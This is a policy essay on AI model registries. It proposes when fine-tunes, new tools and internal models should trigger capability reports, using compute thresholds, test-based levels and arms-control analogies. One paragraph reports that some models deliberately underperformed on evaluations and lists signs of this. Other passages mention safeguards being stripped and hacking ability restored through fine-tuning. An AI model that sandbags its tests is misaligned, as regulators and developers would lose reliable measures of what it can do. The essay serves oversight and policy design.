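A government would most want to hear about the first change, but it uses only about 1/55,000 of the compute needed to reach the threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP. To reach it, the security firm would have to train on almost 17 trillion tokens, more than DeepSeek used to train V3 from scratch. The threshold in effect measures whether somebody has done enough training to build a new model, which reveals little about whether the old one has become dangerous.

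*European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (Technology's Legal Edge, 2025) reports that the Commission expected few current modifications to reach the threshold. A lower threshold would have covered many small firms that adapt open models to ordinary business uses. According to Orrick, a company that does cross the threshold has duties only for its own modification.

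The threshold is also a presumption, so the Commission could still decide that the security firm's change was significant. But the firm would have little reason to tell the Commission about the change, and nobody else would know about it.

A modifier often doesn't know how much compute the original developer used. If it can't estimate the amount, the threshold for a model with systemic risk is a third of 10²⁵ FLOP, or about 3.3 × 10²⁴, according to Freshfields. Under this fallback, the change in the second row would create a new model. Two companies could make identical changes and get different answers because only one could estimate the original compute.

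Afdideh and colleagues cite the legal and management scholars Hacker and Holweg, who argue that the one-third test can miss techniques that use almost no compute, such as editing particular facts in a model or steering its internal calculations while it runs. The Act also has no technical definition of fine-tuning. Afdideh and colleagues sort 48 ways of adapting a model by what changes, why, with what data, for how long and in how much of the model. A registrar could use those headings in a short form for modifiers to describe their changes.

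The alternative is to look at what the model does. *A Framework to Categorise Modified General-Purpose AI Models as New Models* (Pacchiardi, Burden and colleagues, 2025), a study for the Commission's research centre, describes two approaches. One compares the altered model's abilities, or its answers to individual questions, with the original's. The other relies on proxies such as the compute and data used in fine-tuning.

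Comparing abilities would catch the security firm's change, and the scaffold too if the tests covered the whole system. But someone would have to test every altered version that might matter, and a weak test could miss the new ability. Asking what subject the fine-tuning data covered would take less work than testing and be more informative than counting FLOP. A company that fine-tuned a model on hacking examples could then expect more questions than one that fine-tuned it on recipes.

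### Changed models in other laws

California's SB 53 requires the same public report for "a substantially modified version of an existing frontier model" as for a new one. The law does not define the phrase, so the developer is the first to judge whether an update qualifies. K3.1 Pro would probably qualify if its compute exceeded the law's threshold. A smaller update that raised only a hacking score might not, unless the developer took "substantially" to refer to abilities.

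California's SB 53 counts later fine-tuning toward a model's compute, so on a literal reading, a company that slightly fine-tunes someone else's model of 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP may have trained a frontier model itself. The EU rule would leave that company out. The literal reading of SB 53 would produce many duplicate reports on popular open models, and the law does not make clear whether the legislature intended that reading.

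New York's original RAISE bill would have made large developers review their safety plans every year to account for changes in their models' abilities. The quarterly reports that the US Commerce Department proposed in 2024 would also have covered plans for the following six months, so officials would have heard about a large training run in advance.

In China, a company that has filed a recommendation algorithm must update the filing within ten working days if the information in it changes. The deadline is short, but the rule covers only the information required on the form. That does not include hacking ability, so a company would not have to report an increase in it.

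### Model families

McKernon and colleagues proposed the most detailed rule for deciding when a registered model needs a new entry. Within a family of related models, a new version would usually need only its name added. It would need a full submission if it exceeded the family's best member by a set amount, such as 20 percent, in size, training compute, training data or a test of a dangerous ability. It would also need one if it passed a fixed score on such a test.

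Developers would have a reason to put every model in one family, since they could then file less. To discourage this, McKernon and colleagues would require all members of a family to have the same security and the same degree of openness, and would apply any duty that one member triggers to all of them. They would also require a new family for any model released more than two years after the first registration, because a 2030 model could be far more capable than a 2027 model with the same size, data and compute.

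K3.1 Pro shows why the test of abilities matters. It is hardly larger than K3, so a limit on size alone would not have required a full submission, but its hacking score rose by far more than 20 percent, which would have required one. However, McKernon and colleagues acknowledged in 2024 that reliable tests of abilities did not yet exist, and proposed the other measures as substitutes until they did.

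The 20 percent margin also needs a fixed starting point. Suppose a developer releases four versions, each 15 percent better than the last. If the registrar compares each one with the best previous version, none needs a full submission, although the fourth is 75 percent better than the model in the original entry. If the registrar compares each one with the last fully submitted version, the second needs a full submission because it is 32 percent better than the original.

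McKernon and colleagues chose twice-yearly updates because they thought quarterly ones would burden companies without adding much, and yearly ones would leave entries out of date. K3.1 Pro came three months after K3, so a six-month cycle also needs large changes to trigger an update.

Their proposal also covers some models that other people have altered. Under its example thresholds, a model trained with at least 10²³ FLOP must be registered if somebody has shown that it lowers the barrier to cyberattacks or biological weapons, among other dangers. The security firm's fine-tuned model would meet this condition as soon as anyone demonstrated what it could do, but the rule would not apply if the firm never ran the test or kept the result to itself.

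### Plans approved in advance

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) faces a similar problem with medical device software that manufacturers keep retraining. A manufacturer normally needs a new review before it makes a significant change to a device. Since 2022, the law has let it submit a predetermined change control plan with its original application instead. The plan describes the changes the manufacturer expects to make, how it will develop and test them, and their benefits and risks. If the FDA accepts the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without applying again.

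Suppose a company sells software that marks possible tumours on lung scans. Its plan might allow it to retrain the software on images from new brands of scanner, as long as each version finds at least as many tumours on a fixed set of scans and raises no more false alarms. An update that met these conditions could be released immediately. A version that also looked for heart disease would need a new application, because the plan did not cover it.

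An AI developer could file a similar plan with its registry entry. The plan might list routine updates, such as better translation or faster answers, and promise to run the same hacking and biology tests after each one. If a score rose more than five points above the one in the original entry, the developer would have to file again before releasing the update. The developer would only need to log updates that stayed within the plan.

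The FDA has two advantages that a registry would lack. It can keep a device off the market, while a registry without licensing powers could only decide which changes need a report. Also, a lung-scan program performs one task, so its manufacturer can foresee most of the changes that matter, whereas the maker of a general-purpose model may not know which abilities the next round of training will add. A fixed set of tests would partly solve this second problem, because the developer would not have to predict which update would raise a score.

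A plan also binds only the company that files it. If a model's weights are open, the plan would cover the developer's own new versions but not what anyone else did with the old ones.

Experience with medical AI also suggests that officials would have to insist on detailed plans. Afdideh and colleagues cite audits of older and recent FDA submissions which found that manufacturers often left out technical information needed to judge how reliable a model was and how it would change. If a registrar accepted plans with similar gaps, developers could change their models without the registrar learning what had changed.

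## A draft definition of a reportable capability, tested on cases

The drafting methods that arms negotiators use can be combined in a single rule for AI. The wording below is an illustration that no government or researcher has proposed, and its numbers are only examples. It assumes a national registry that can fine developers for failing to report but cannot stop them from releasing a model. Training compute determines who has to file a return, and test results determine what the return contains.

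| Clause | Draft wording | Arms device it borrows |
|---|---|---|
| Who files | Anyone who trains a model with more than 10²⁵ FLOP files a return. Anyone who fine-tunes another developer's registered model on material from a listed area sends a short notice. | The Chemical Weapons Convention's quantity limits |
| Unit | An entry covers a base model and every version and scaffold built on it. A version whose further training adds more than 1 percent to the model's training compute needs its own entry. | The CFE lists' "all models and versions" |
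| Capabilities | The developer declares the level its model reaches in each listed area, and any unlisted ability it considers as dangerous. | The Chemical Weapons Convention's schedules, backed by a broad definition |
| Attribution | The base model has the highest level that any version or scaffold in its entry has shown, whoever ran the test. | The INF Treaty's rule that one long flight counted for every missile of a type |
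| Testing conditions | The developer states the tools, attempts, computing budget, sample size and tester. It tests without safeguards, up to a budget the registrar sets, and after fine-tuning if it will publish the weights. | The MTCR's rule for measuring a missile's range with full tanks |
| Updates | The developer files within 14 days of letting staff use a new model in their work, of giving a model tools to run code or control equipment, or of learning of a higher test result. It files 30 days before publishing weights. It reviews every entry quarterly and retests models that have changed. | The CFE duty to announce new types and versions |
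| Leaving a level | A model drops a level only if a tester chosen by the registrar finds it clearly below the threshold and nobody's objection is still open. The finding lapses after a year. Models with published weights cannot drop a level. | The CFE rule that a converted helicopter counted while any state objected |
| Nil returns | A developer with nothing to declare files a return anyway and marks each area "tested" or "not tested". An untested area takes the level of the strongest registered model trained with no more compute. | The UN Register's nil return, and the CFE rule that an unlisted version of a troop carrier counted as a troop carrier |
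| Public and confidential parts | The public sees each released model's levels and scores. The registrar sees how the developer obtained them. | CFE inspections, where escorts could cover a vehicle's radios |
| Revision | A panel reviews the areas and levels every six months and decides by a two-thirds vote. Models already registered keep their levels. | The UN Register's expert reviews, without the consensus rule |

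The list of capability areas needs a performance level for each.

| Area | Level 1 | Level 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Software attack | Exploits unknown flaws in at least 50 percent of a random sample of programs, with ten attempts at each | Takes over a defended test network in at least 10 percent of attempts |
| Biological and chemical weapons | Beginners who use it complete a set of laboratory steps at least twice as often as beginners with only the internet | Can stand in for a leading specialist on a weapons team, in the judgement of a government panel |
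| AI research | Completes half of a set of tasks that each take a skilled engineer a week | Doubles its developer's rate of progress, or the developer expects this within six months |

Developers already use levels of this kind. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) counts twelve companies with published safety policies, and every policy METR studied for the first edition, in 2024, used capability thresholds. The three areas are a minimum. McKernon and colleagues also list nuclear technology and a model's ability to copy itself and adapt without human help.

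### Why entering a level is easier than leaving it

Under the draft, a model reaches a level unless the whole margin of error around its score is below the threshold. With a sample of 100 programs, 41 successes are therefore enough for Level 1 in software attack. *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations* (2025) similarly proposes treating test results as lower bounds, because an untried prompt or scaffold could bring out more capability. It also proposes testing models both before and after adding safeguards. Removing safeguards could cost as little as $200, according to the Centre for Future Generations' *Why we should regulate AI before deployment*.

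Moving a model out of a level requires evidence that it lacks an ability, and *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) concludes that current tests are not good enough to provide it. Researchers disagree about who should bear the burden of proof. According to *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025), Righetti assumes that policymakers will have to prove that a model is dangerous, while Miotti and Wasil want developers to supply "affirmative evidence of safety", as companies in other high-risk industries do. Under the draft, the regulator needs only a score to place a model in a level, and the developer must show that the ability is absent to move it out.

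A tester also has to consider whether the model is deliberately underperforming, as some models did in experiments that the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes. *Emergent Strategic Reasoning Risks in AI* (2026) lists signs of this: uneven results on equally hard tasks, correct reasoning followed by a wrong answer, and test scores well below the model's performance in real work. A tester who found any of these could not certify that the model was below the threshold.

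The finding lapses after a year because people discover better ways to use the same model. Models with published weights cannot drop a level, because copies of the original stay in circulation even if the developer releases a weaker version.

### An open-weight model trained without hacking data

Suppose a developer removes hacking material from its training data, as Moonshot did for K3.1 Pro, and plans to publish the weights. The model succeeds on 30 of 100 programs. With the margin of error, its success rate is between 21 and 39 percent, so the model as it stands is below Level 1.

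Because the weights will be open, the developer must also test the model after fine-tuning. If practice on hacking exercises adds 28 points, about as much as it added to Qwen 3.5 in the *CyberFactory* experiment, the model scores 58 and reaches Level 1. The registrar learns this 30 days before anyone can download the weights. A rule that covered only the model as released would not have counted this capability.

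The outcome depends on how much fine-tuning the registrar requires. Biology ability may be harder to restore than hacking ability, since the filtered models that O'Brien and colleagues trained resisted a good deal of fine-tuning on the missing material. A registrar with a small testing budget could record such a model as below the level, even though an attacker with more money could restore the ability. The draft definition would miss this until somebody reported a higher result.

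The developer could fairly complain that it gets no credit for the filtering, because a model that scored 58 without any fine-tuning would also be at Level 1. Publishing both scores would let readers see that one model needs fine-tuning to become dangerous and the other doesn't.

By contrast, the US government's voluntary review of new models reportedly exempts open-weight models from US companies (Hess, 2026, *Open weight models excluded from US frontier model review*). A rule with that exemption would not cover this model.

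### A hosted model given new tools

A company sells access to a model that scored 30 percent on the same test in January. In February the company lets it search the web, and in March it adds a memory for long tasks. Neither change requires an immediate update. At the end of March the model scores 38 percent on the quarterly retest, with a margin of error that runs from 28 to 48 percent, which is still below Level 1. In April the company lets the model write and run code on a rented computer. That change requires a retest within 14 days, and the model scores 52 percent and reaches Level 1.

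The draft takes its timing from *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues, 2026), a guide to reporting on models that companies use internally. The guide would not require a new report for a single added tool, but would require quarterly reports in case many small changes add up to a large one. If a change undermined the developer's previous argument that the model was safe to use, the developer would have 14 days to submit a new one.

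The draft would miss results that customers don't report. A customer who connects the model to better tools might reach 60 and tell nobody. The attribution rule would cover that result, but the registrar could apply it only after learning of the result.

The draft definition would also cover some harmless changes. Suppose a company adds a tool that only runs spreadsheet formulas. This counts as running code, so the company has to pay for a test that finds nothing. A narrower description of the tool would avoid this cost, but companies could dispute it, as they did the wording on intrusion software.

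### A small fine-tune by a third party

A security firm fine-tunes someone else's open model on 300 million tokens of hacking examples, and the model's score rises from 30 to 60. The EU would presume this to be a new model if the extra training used a third of the original compute, but it used far less. Under the draft, the firm must send a notice because its data is about hacking, but it doesn't need its own entry because it added less than 1 percent to the compute. Its test result moves the base model to Level 1.

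For an open model this is the right result, because anyone can repeat the training. The result is less fair to a company that hosts its model and lets customers fine-tune private copies. Its other customers cannot use the security firm's copy, but the model they use would also be listed at Level 1. A better draft would let the host register the fine-tuned copy separately if the host could show that it stops other customers from doing the same training.

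The notice requirement would also apply to a university that fine-tunes a model on its computer security lectures. Including the university would be a mistake, but it would create little work, because the university would only have to file a short form giving the subject and amount of data and the name of the base model.

A criminal group would not send a notice. The registry would still be of some use if the developer had fine-tuned the model when first testing it, because the entry would already be at Level 1. Officials would know that people could obtain the ability, but not who had done so.

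*The case for mandatory pre-deployment safety audits*, a forum post, would instead apply the rules first to the companies that spend the most and widen them after certain events, such as a mid-sized developer demonstrating a dangerous capability, the release of a capable open model or documented misuse. That would spare small firms the notices, but the registrar would hear about the security firm's model only after one of those events.

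### A strong model used only inside its developer

According to Delaney and colleagues, Anthropic's staff had access to an early version of Claude Mythos Preview from 24 February 2026, six weeks before the company announced the model on 7 April. OpenAI used GPT-4 internally for about six months before releasing it in 2023.

McKernon and colleagues would require registration only before public release. They argue that earlier registration would make entries less reliable, because a developer cannot yet report its final compute or test results, and would force developers to register many models the public never sees. They accept that a model can do harm before release, and think governments should eventually require earlier reports.

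Under the draft, an entry for Mythos Preview would have been due by 10 March, four weeks before the announcement. The draft would also cover a model that doubled its developer's rate of research but was never released outside the company. Such models may become more common. Delaney and colleagues expect that companies may become reluctant to release models that speed up AI research, because they would help competitors.

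Developers also create many short-lived experimental versions, and requiring an entry for each would produce paperwork of little value. Most would fall under the base model's entry. For the rest, a registrar could follow Delaney and colleagues, who would let a company report on its riskiest internal model and explain why the same argument covers the others.

The draft would miss a model that staff were only testing, even though it could be stolen. It would also fail to catch a company that lied, because no outsider can test a model that only its developer holds. Two measures would make lying riskier. *What information should be shared with whom "before and during training"?* (2025) proposes that developers disclose where a large training run is taking place, how they are protecting it, and which groups will test the model and for how long. A registrar who knew about a run could ask why no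 entry followed. Employees could also report the omission if the law protected them from retaliation.

### Who sees what

A public list of dangerous models could help someone who wants to misuse one. An entry that showed an open model at Level 2 in software attack would tell a criminal what to download. Kolt and colleagues, who made an early case for reporting of this kind in 2024, listed the risk that malicious actors would intercept or exploit the reports. They proposed giving different information to different recipients, and the draft could have four tiers:

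| Who | What they see |
|---|---|
| Everyone | Each released model's name, developer, levels, scores and test dates, and whether an outsider ran the tests; for unreleased models, only the developer and the level |
| Independent experts, and developers that file their own returns | Evidence of dangerous abilities, safety incidents and safeguards |
| The registrar | Test questions, scaffolds, fine-tuning methods and training details |
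| A small security unit in the registrar's office | How the company vets staff and controls access to the weights |

The fourth tier follows Delaney and colleagues, who want companies to submit this information in a separate confidential annex because it could guide a dishonest employee. They also suggest that companies deciding what to redact should consider that a misbehaving AI system might read the published version.

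The public tier gives criminals little new information, since developers advertise their test scores and anyone can try an open model. The methods that produced a high score are more sensitive. *The Singapore Consensus* also distinguishes testing for a dangerous ability from methods of drawing out more of it.

Publishing less also has drawbacks. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) sets out a range of options for publishing the results of outside reviews. If nothing is public, companies may be more willing to let reviewers in, but they face no public pressure to fix what the reviewers find. Publishing only the fact that a review took place discloses the review but not its findings. Standard ratings let readers compare companies, as the draft's levels would. If the full report is published, the company could have a limited time to correct errors and request redactions, while the reviewers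 keep control of the text.

*Algorithmic Opacity as a Principal-Agent Problem* (2026) argues that such choices should not be left to the organisation that holds the information, because it will weigh its own costs more heavily than the public's benefit. The draft would therefore have the registrar decide what to redact. Anthropic, by contrast, chose which evidence to remove from METR's assessment of its research.

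The levels should be public even if the test questions are secret. The United States has recently kept both out of public view. On 2 June 2026, President Trump ordered three agencies to develop a classified process for measuring models' hacking abilities and to set the threshold at which a model counts as a "covered frontier model", according to McDermott's *New executive order shifts US AI policy toward national security*. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reports that the administration finished the accompanying framework for testing models in August but did not publish it. In October, Conner's *The Many Open Questions* (2026) still found it unclear which models the framework covered and whether developers could share them with other governments.

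Keeping test questions secret stops developers from training their models on the answers, but if the threshold is also secret, developers cannot tell whether they must report, and outsiders cannot tell whether officials apply the rule evenly. A secret threshold also favours companies that officials have briefed. Stan (2026), in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, reports that the large companies had read the American rules while open-source developers were mostly left out of the preview.

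### Avoiding the tests

If a high score creates duties, a developer may prefer not to know its score. Kolt and colleagues warned that a legal duty to disclose test results might deter some developers from rigorous testing. But they added that a developer that had to publish its results might be less willing to neglect safety to move faster.

The rule for untested areas is meant to remove the reward for not testing. Suppose a developer has a new model, and the strongest registered model trained with the same compute or less is at Level 1. If the developer skips the test, its model is also registered at Level 1. A developer that expects a low score therefore has a reason to test, because that score would take its model out of Level 1.

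This works only partly, because a developer that suspects its model is at Level 2 can still skip the test and stay at Level 1. The rule also doesn't cover the first model to reach a level, since there is no registered model to compare it with. The registrar would need the power to order a test or run one itself. Otherwise the draft would repeat the weakness of the INF Treaty's rule for ballistic missiles, which counted only what a state had flown.

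A developer could also test without trying hard. *The Watchtower Imperative* (2026) argues that companies design evaluations to confirm that a product is ready to launch rather than to find as many failures as possible. Setting a testing budget makes weak testing harder, but a determined company could spend the whole budget on poor methods, and only a second tester would notice.

Kolt and colleagues suggest safe harbours, which protect companies from legal liability arising from what they report. A safe harbour would reduce a company's fear that a high score could be used against it in court. The protection should cover the act of reporting but not the harm a model later causes. Otherwise, a company could file a return to escape responsibility for releasing a model it knew was dangerous.

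The biology test also creates a practical problem, because no developer can recruit beginners, train them in laboratory safety and complete a trial within 14 days. The rule for untested areas would apply until the trial ended, so a harmless model could spend months at Level 1 because a similar model had reached it.

### Costs and outdated definitions

Testing costs much the same for a small company as for a large one. If a software test makes ten attempts at each of 100 programs, and each attempt uses $20 of computing, the developer spends $20,000 every time it tests, not including staff. That would hardly matter to a company with billions in revenue, but it might matter to a start-up that had spent most of its money on training. A laboratory trial would cost far more.

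The 10²⁵ FLOP threshold exempts most small firms from filing, and a firm that only fine-tunes has to submit a notice instead of a test. The government could test the remaining firms' models itself. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026), commenting on a blueprint for American rules, points out that with roughly five leading laboratories, government testing could be faster and more independent than a new industry of private assessors. It also warns that a testing requirement is effective only if the agency has enough staff and tools to keep up with every release. If the registrar could not test promptly, models would stay at the wrong levels, and this would be hardest on small developers.

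The definitions will also go out of date. The Institute for Law & AI uses the term "governance misspecification" for cases where a measure that a law relies on stops working as its drafters intended. The compute threshold is the most vulnerable to this. If the compute needed for a given performance kept halving every eight months, an ability that needs 10²⁵ FLOP today would need about 6 × 10²⁴ after six months and 4 × 10²³ after three years. If a panel reviewed the threshold as rarely as the UN Register's experts meet, then by its next review, models trained with about a twentieth of the compute would have the same ability and would not have to be reported.

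Toner and Fist argued that the regulator must have the authority to update its criteria regularly. They also suggested starting with the assessments developers already run and turning these into specific requirements over time. Starting there suits a first version of the levels, which would otherwise rest on guesses.

Between meetings, the duty to declare any unlisted ability that the developer considers dangerous would fill some of the gap. This duty is weak because it relies on the developer's judgement, but it gives the registrar grounds to ask about abilities the panel had not foreseen. The two-thirds vote stops one member from blocking a change, but a majority could still weaken the levels after lobbying. The panel should therefore have to publish its reasons, which the UN Register's expert groups often don't do.

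### Rivals and declarations between states

A developer may also object that its competitors will not report. Kolt and colleagues suggested sharing safety information only with developers that contribute reports. They also suggested that participants in a voluntary scheme could pay a deposit, which they would get back gradually by reporting in good faith. In a compulsory national registry, fines would give developers a reason to report, but they would not reach a foreign company that doesn't operate in the country.

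It matters less than it may seem if foreign developers don't declare their models, because the confidential tiers keep a domestic developer's methods from its foreign rivals, and officials can test foreign open models themselves, as the British and American institutes did with Kimi K3. The main gap is foreign models that stay on their developers' servers, which governments could cover only by exchanging declarations.

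In July 2026 the UN Secretary-General reported that an advisory board on disarmament is studying ways for states to build confidence in one another. The United Nations' *Work of the Advisory Board on Disarmament Matters* (2026) lists voluntary transparency declarations, notices of incidents and agreed terminology as possible measures for new technologies. The board expects such measures to be gradual and non-binding in the near term. It also raised questions familiar from arms registers: whether measures for military AI should address safety, security or both, whom they should apply to, and what outcomes they should prevent. States with little technical capacity might be unable to take part, which could create two tiers of membership. Full recommendations are due in June 2027.

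In September 2026, leaders and ministers from 20 countries and the president of the European Commission called on UN members to explore an institution that could set standards, enable verification and "convene states when capability thresholds are crossed". Their statement, *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026), had no American or Chinese signatories when the Finnish president's office published it. An institution could hardly convene states over a threshold unless they had first agreed how to measure it.

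On 9 November nine governments and nine companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, signed a declaration in Paris. The developers committed to disclosing their models' capabilities, limitations and known risks. The signatories also agreed to publish the non-sensitive findings of their evaluations in a standard format and to create a shared public repository, according to the Dutch Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026). The declaration is the closest states have come to a common AI register, but it sets no capability levels or reporting dates, and the United States and China did not sign it.

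Researchers have proposed stronger arrangements. Belfield's *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2024) proposes an international agency to monitor national rules, much as the International Atomic Energy Agency inspects nuclear sites. States without certified rules could not import advanced chips. This restriction would give governments a reason to join that the UN Register never offered, though it would have less effect on a country that makes its own chips. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) proposes a coalition led by the United States and China that would limit the scale of training. Because the parties would not trust one another, they would verify the limits by tracking chips. Both proposals rely on compute, which outsiders can check more easily than abilities.

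The draft could support a modest exchange of information in the meantime. Each state would report annually how many models its developers had at each level, without naming unreleased ones. States could also report which foreign models their data centres host, so that some models would appear in two returns, as an arms sale does in the UN Register. If one state declared two models at Level 2 and another reported hosting three of that state's models at Level 2, officials could ask about the discrepancy. This cross-check would miss a model that a company ran in its own country for its own staff.

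The returns would be comparable only if both states used the same tests. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* found that countries, and even American states, still disagree on key definitions and scope. The advisory board's survey found that transparency measures tend to lose participants when they stand alone, and that the UN Register has kept its value partly through its links with the Arms Trade Treaty. This suggests that an AI return would be more likely to last if governments could compile it from their existing domestic registries.
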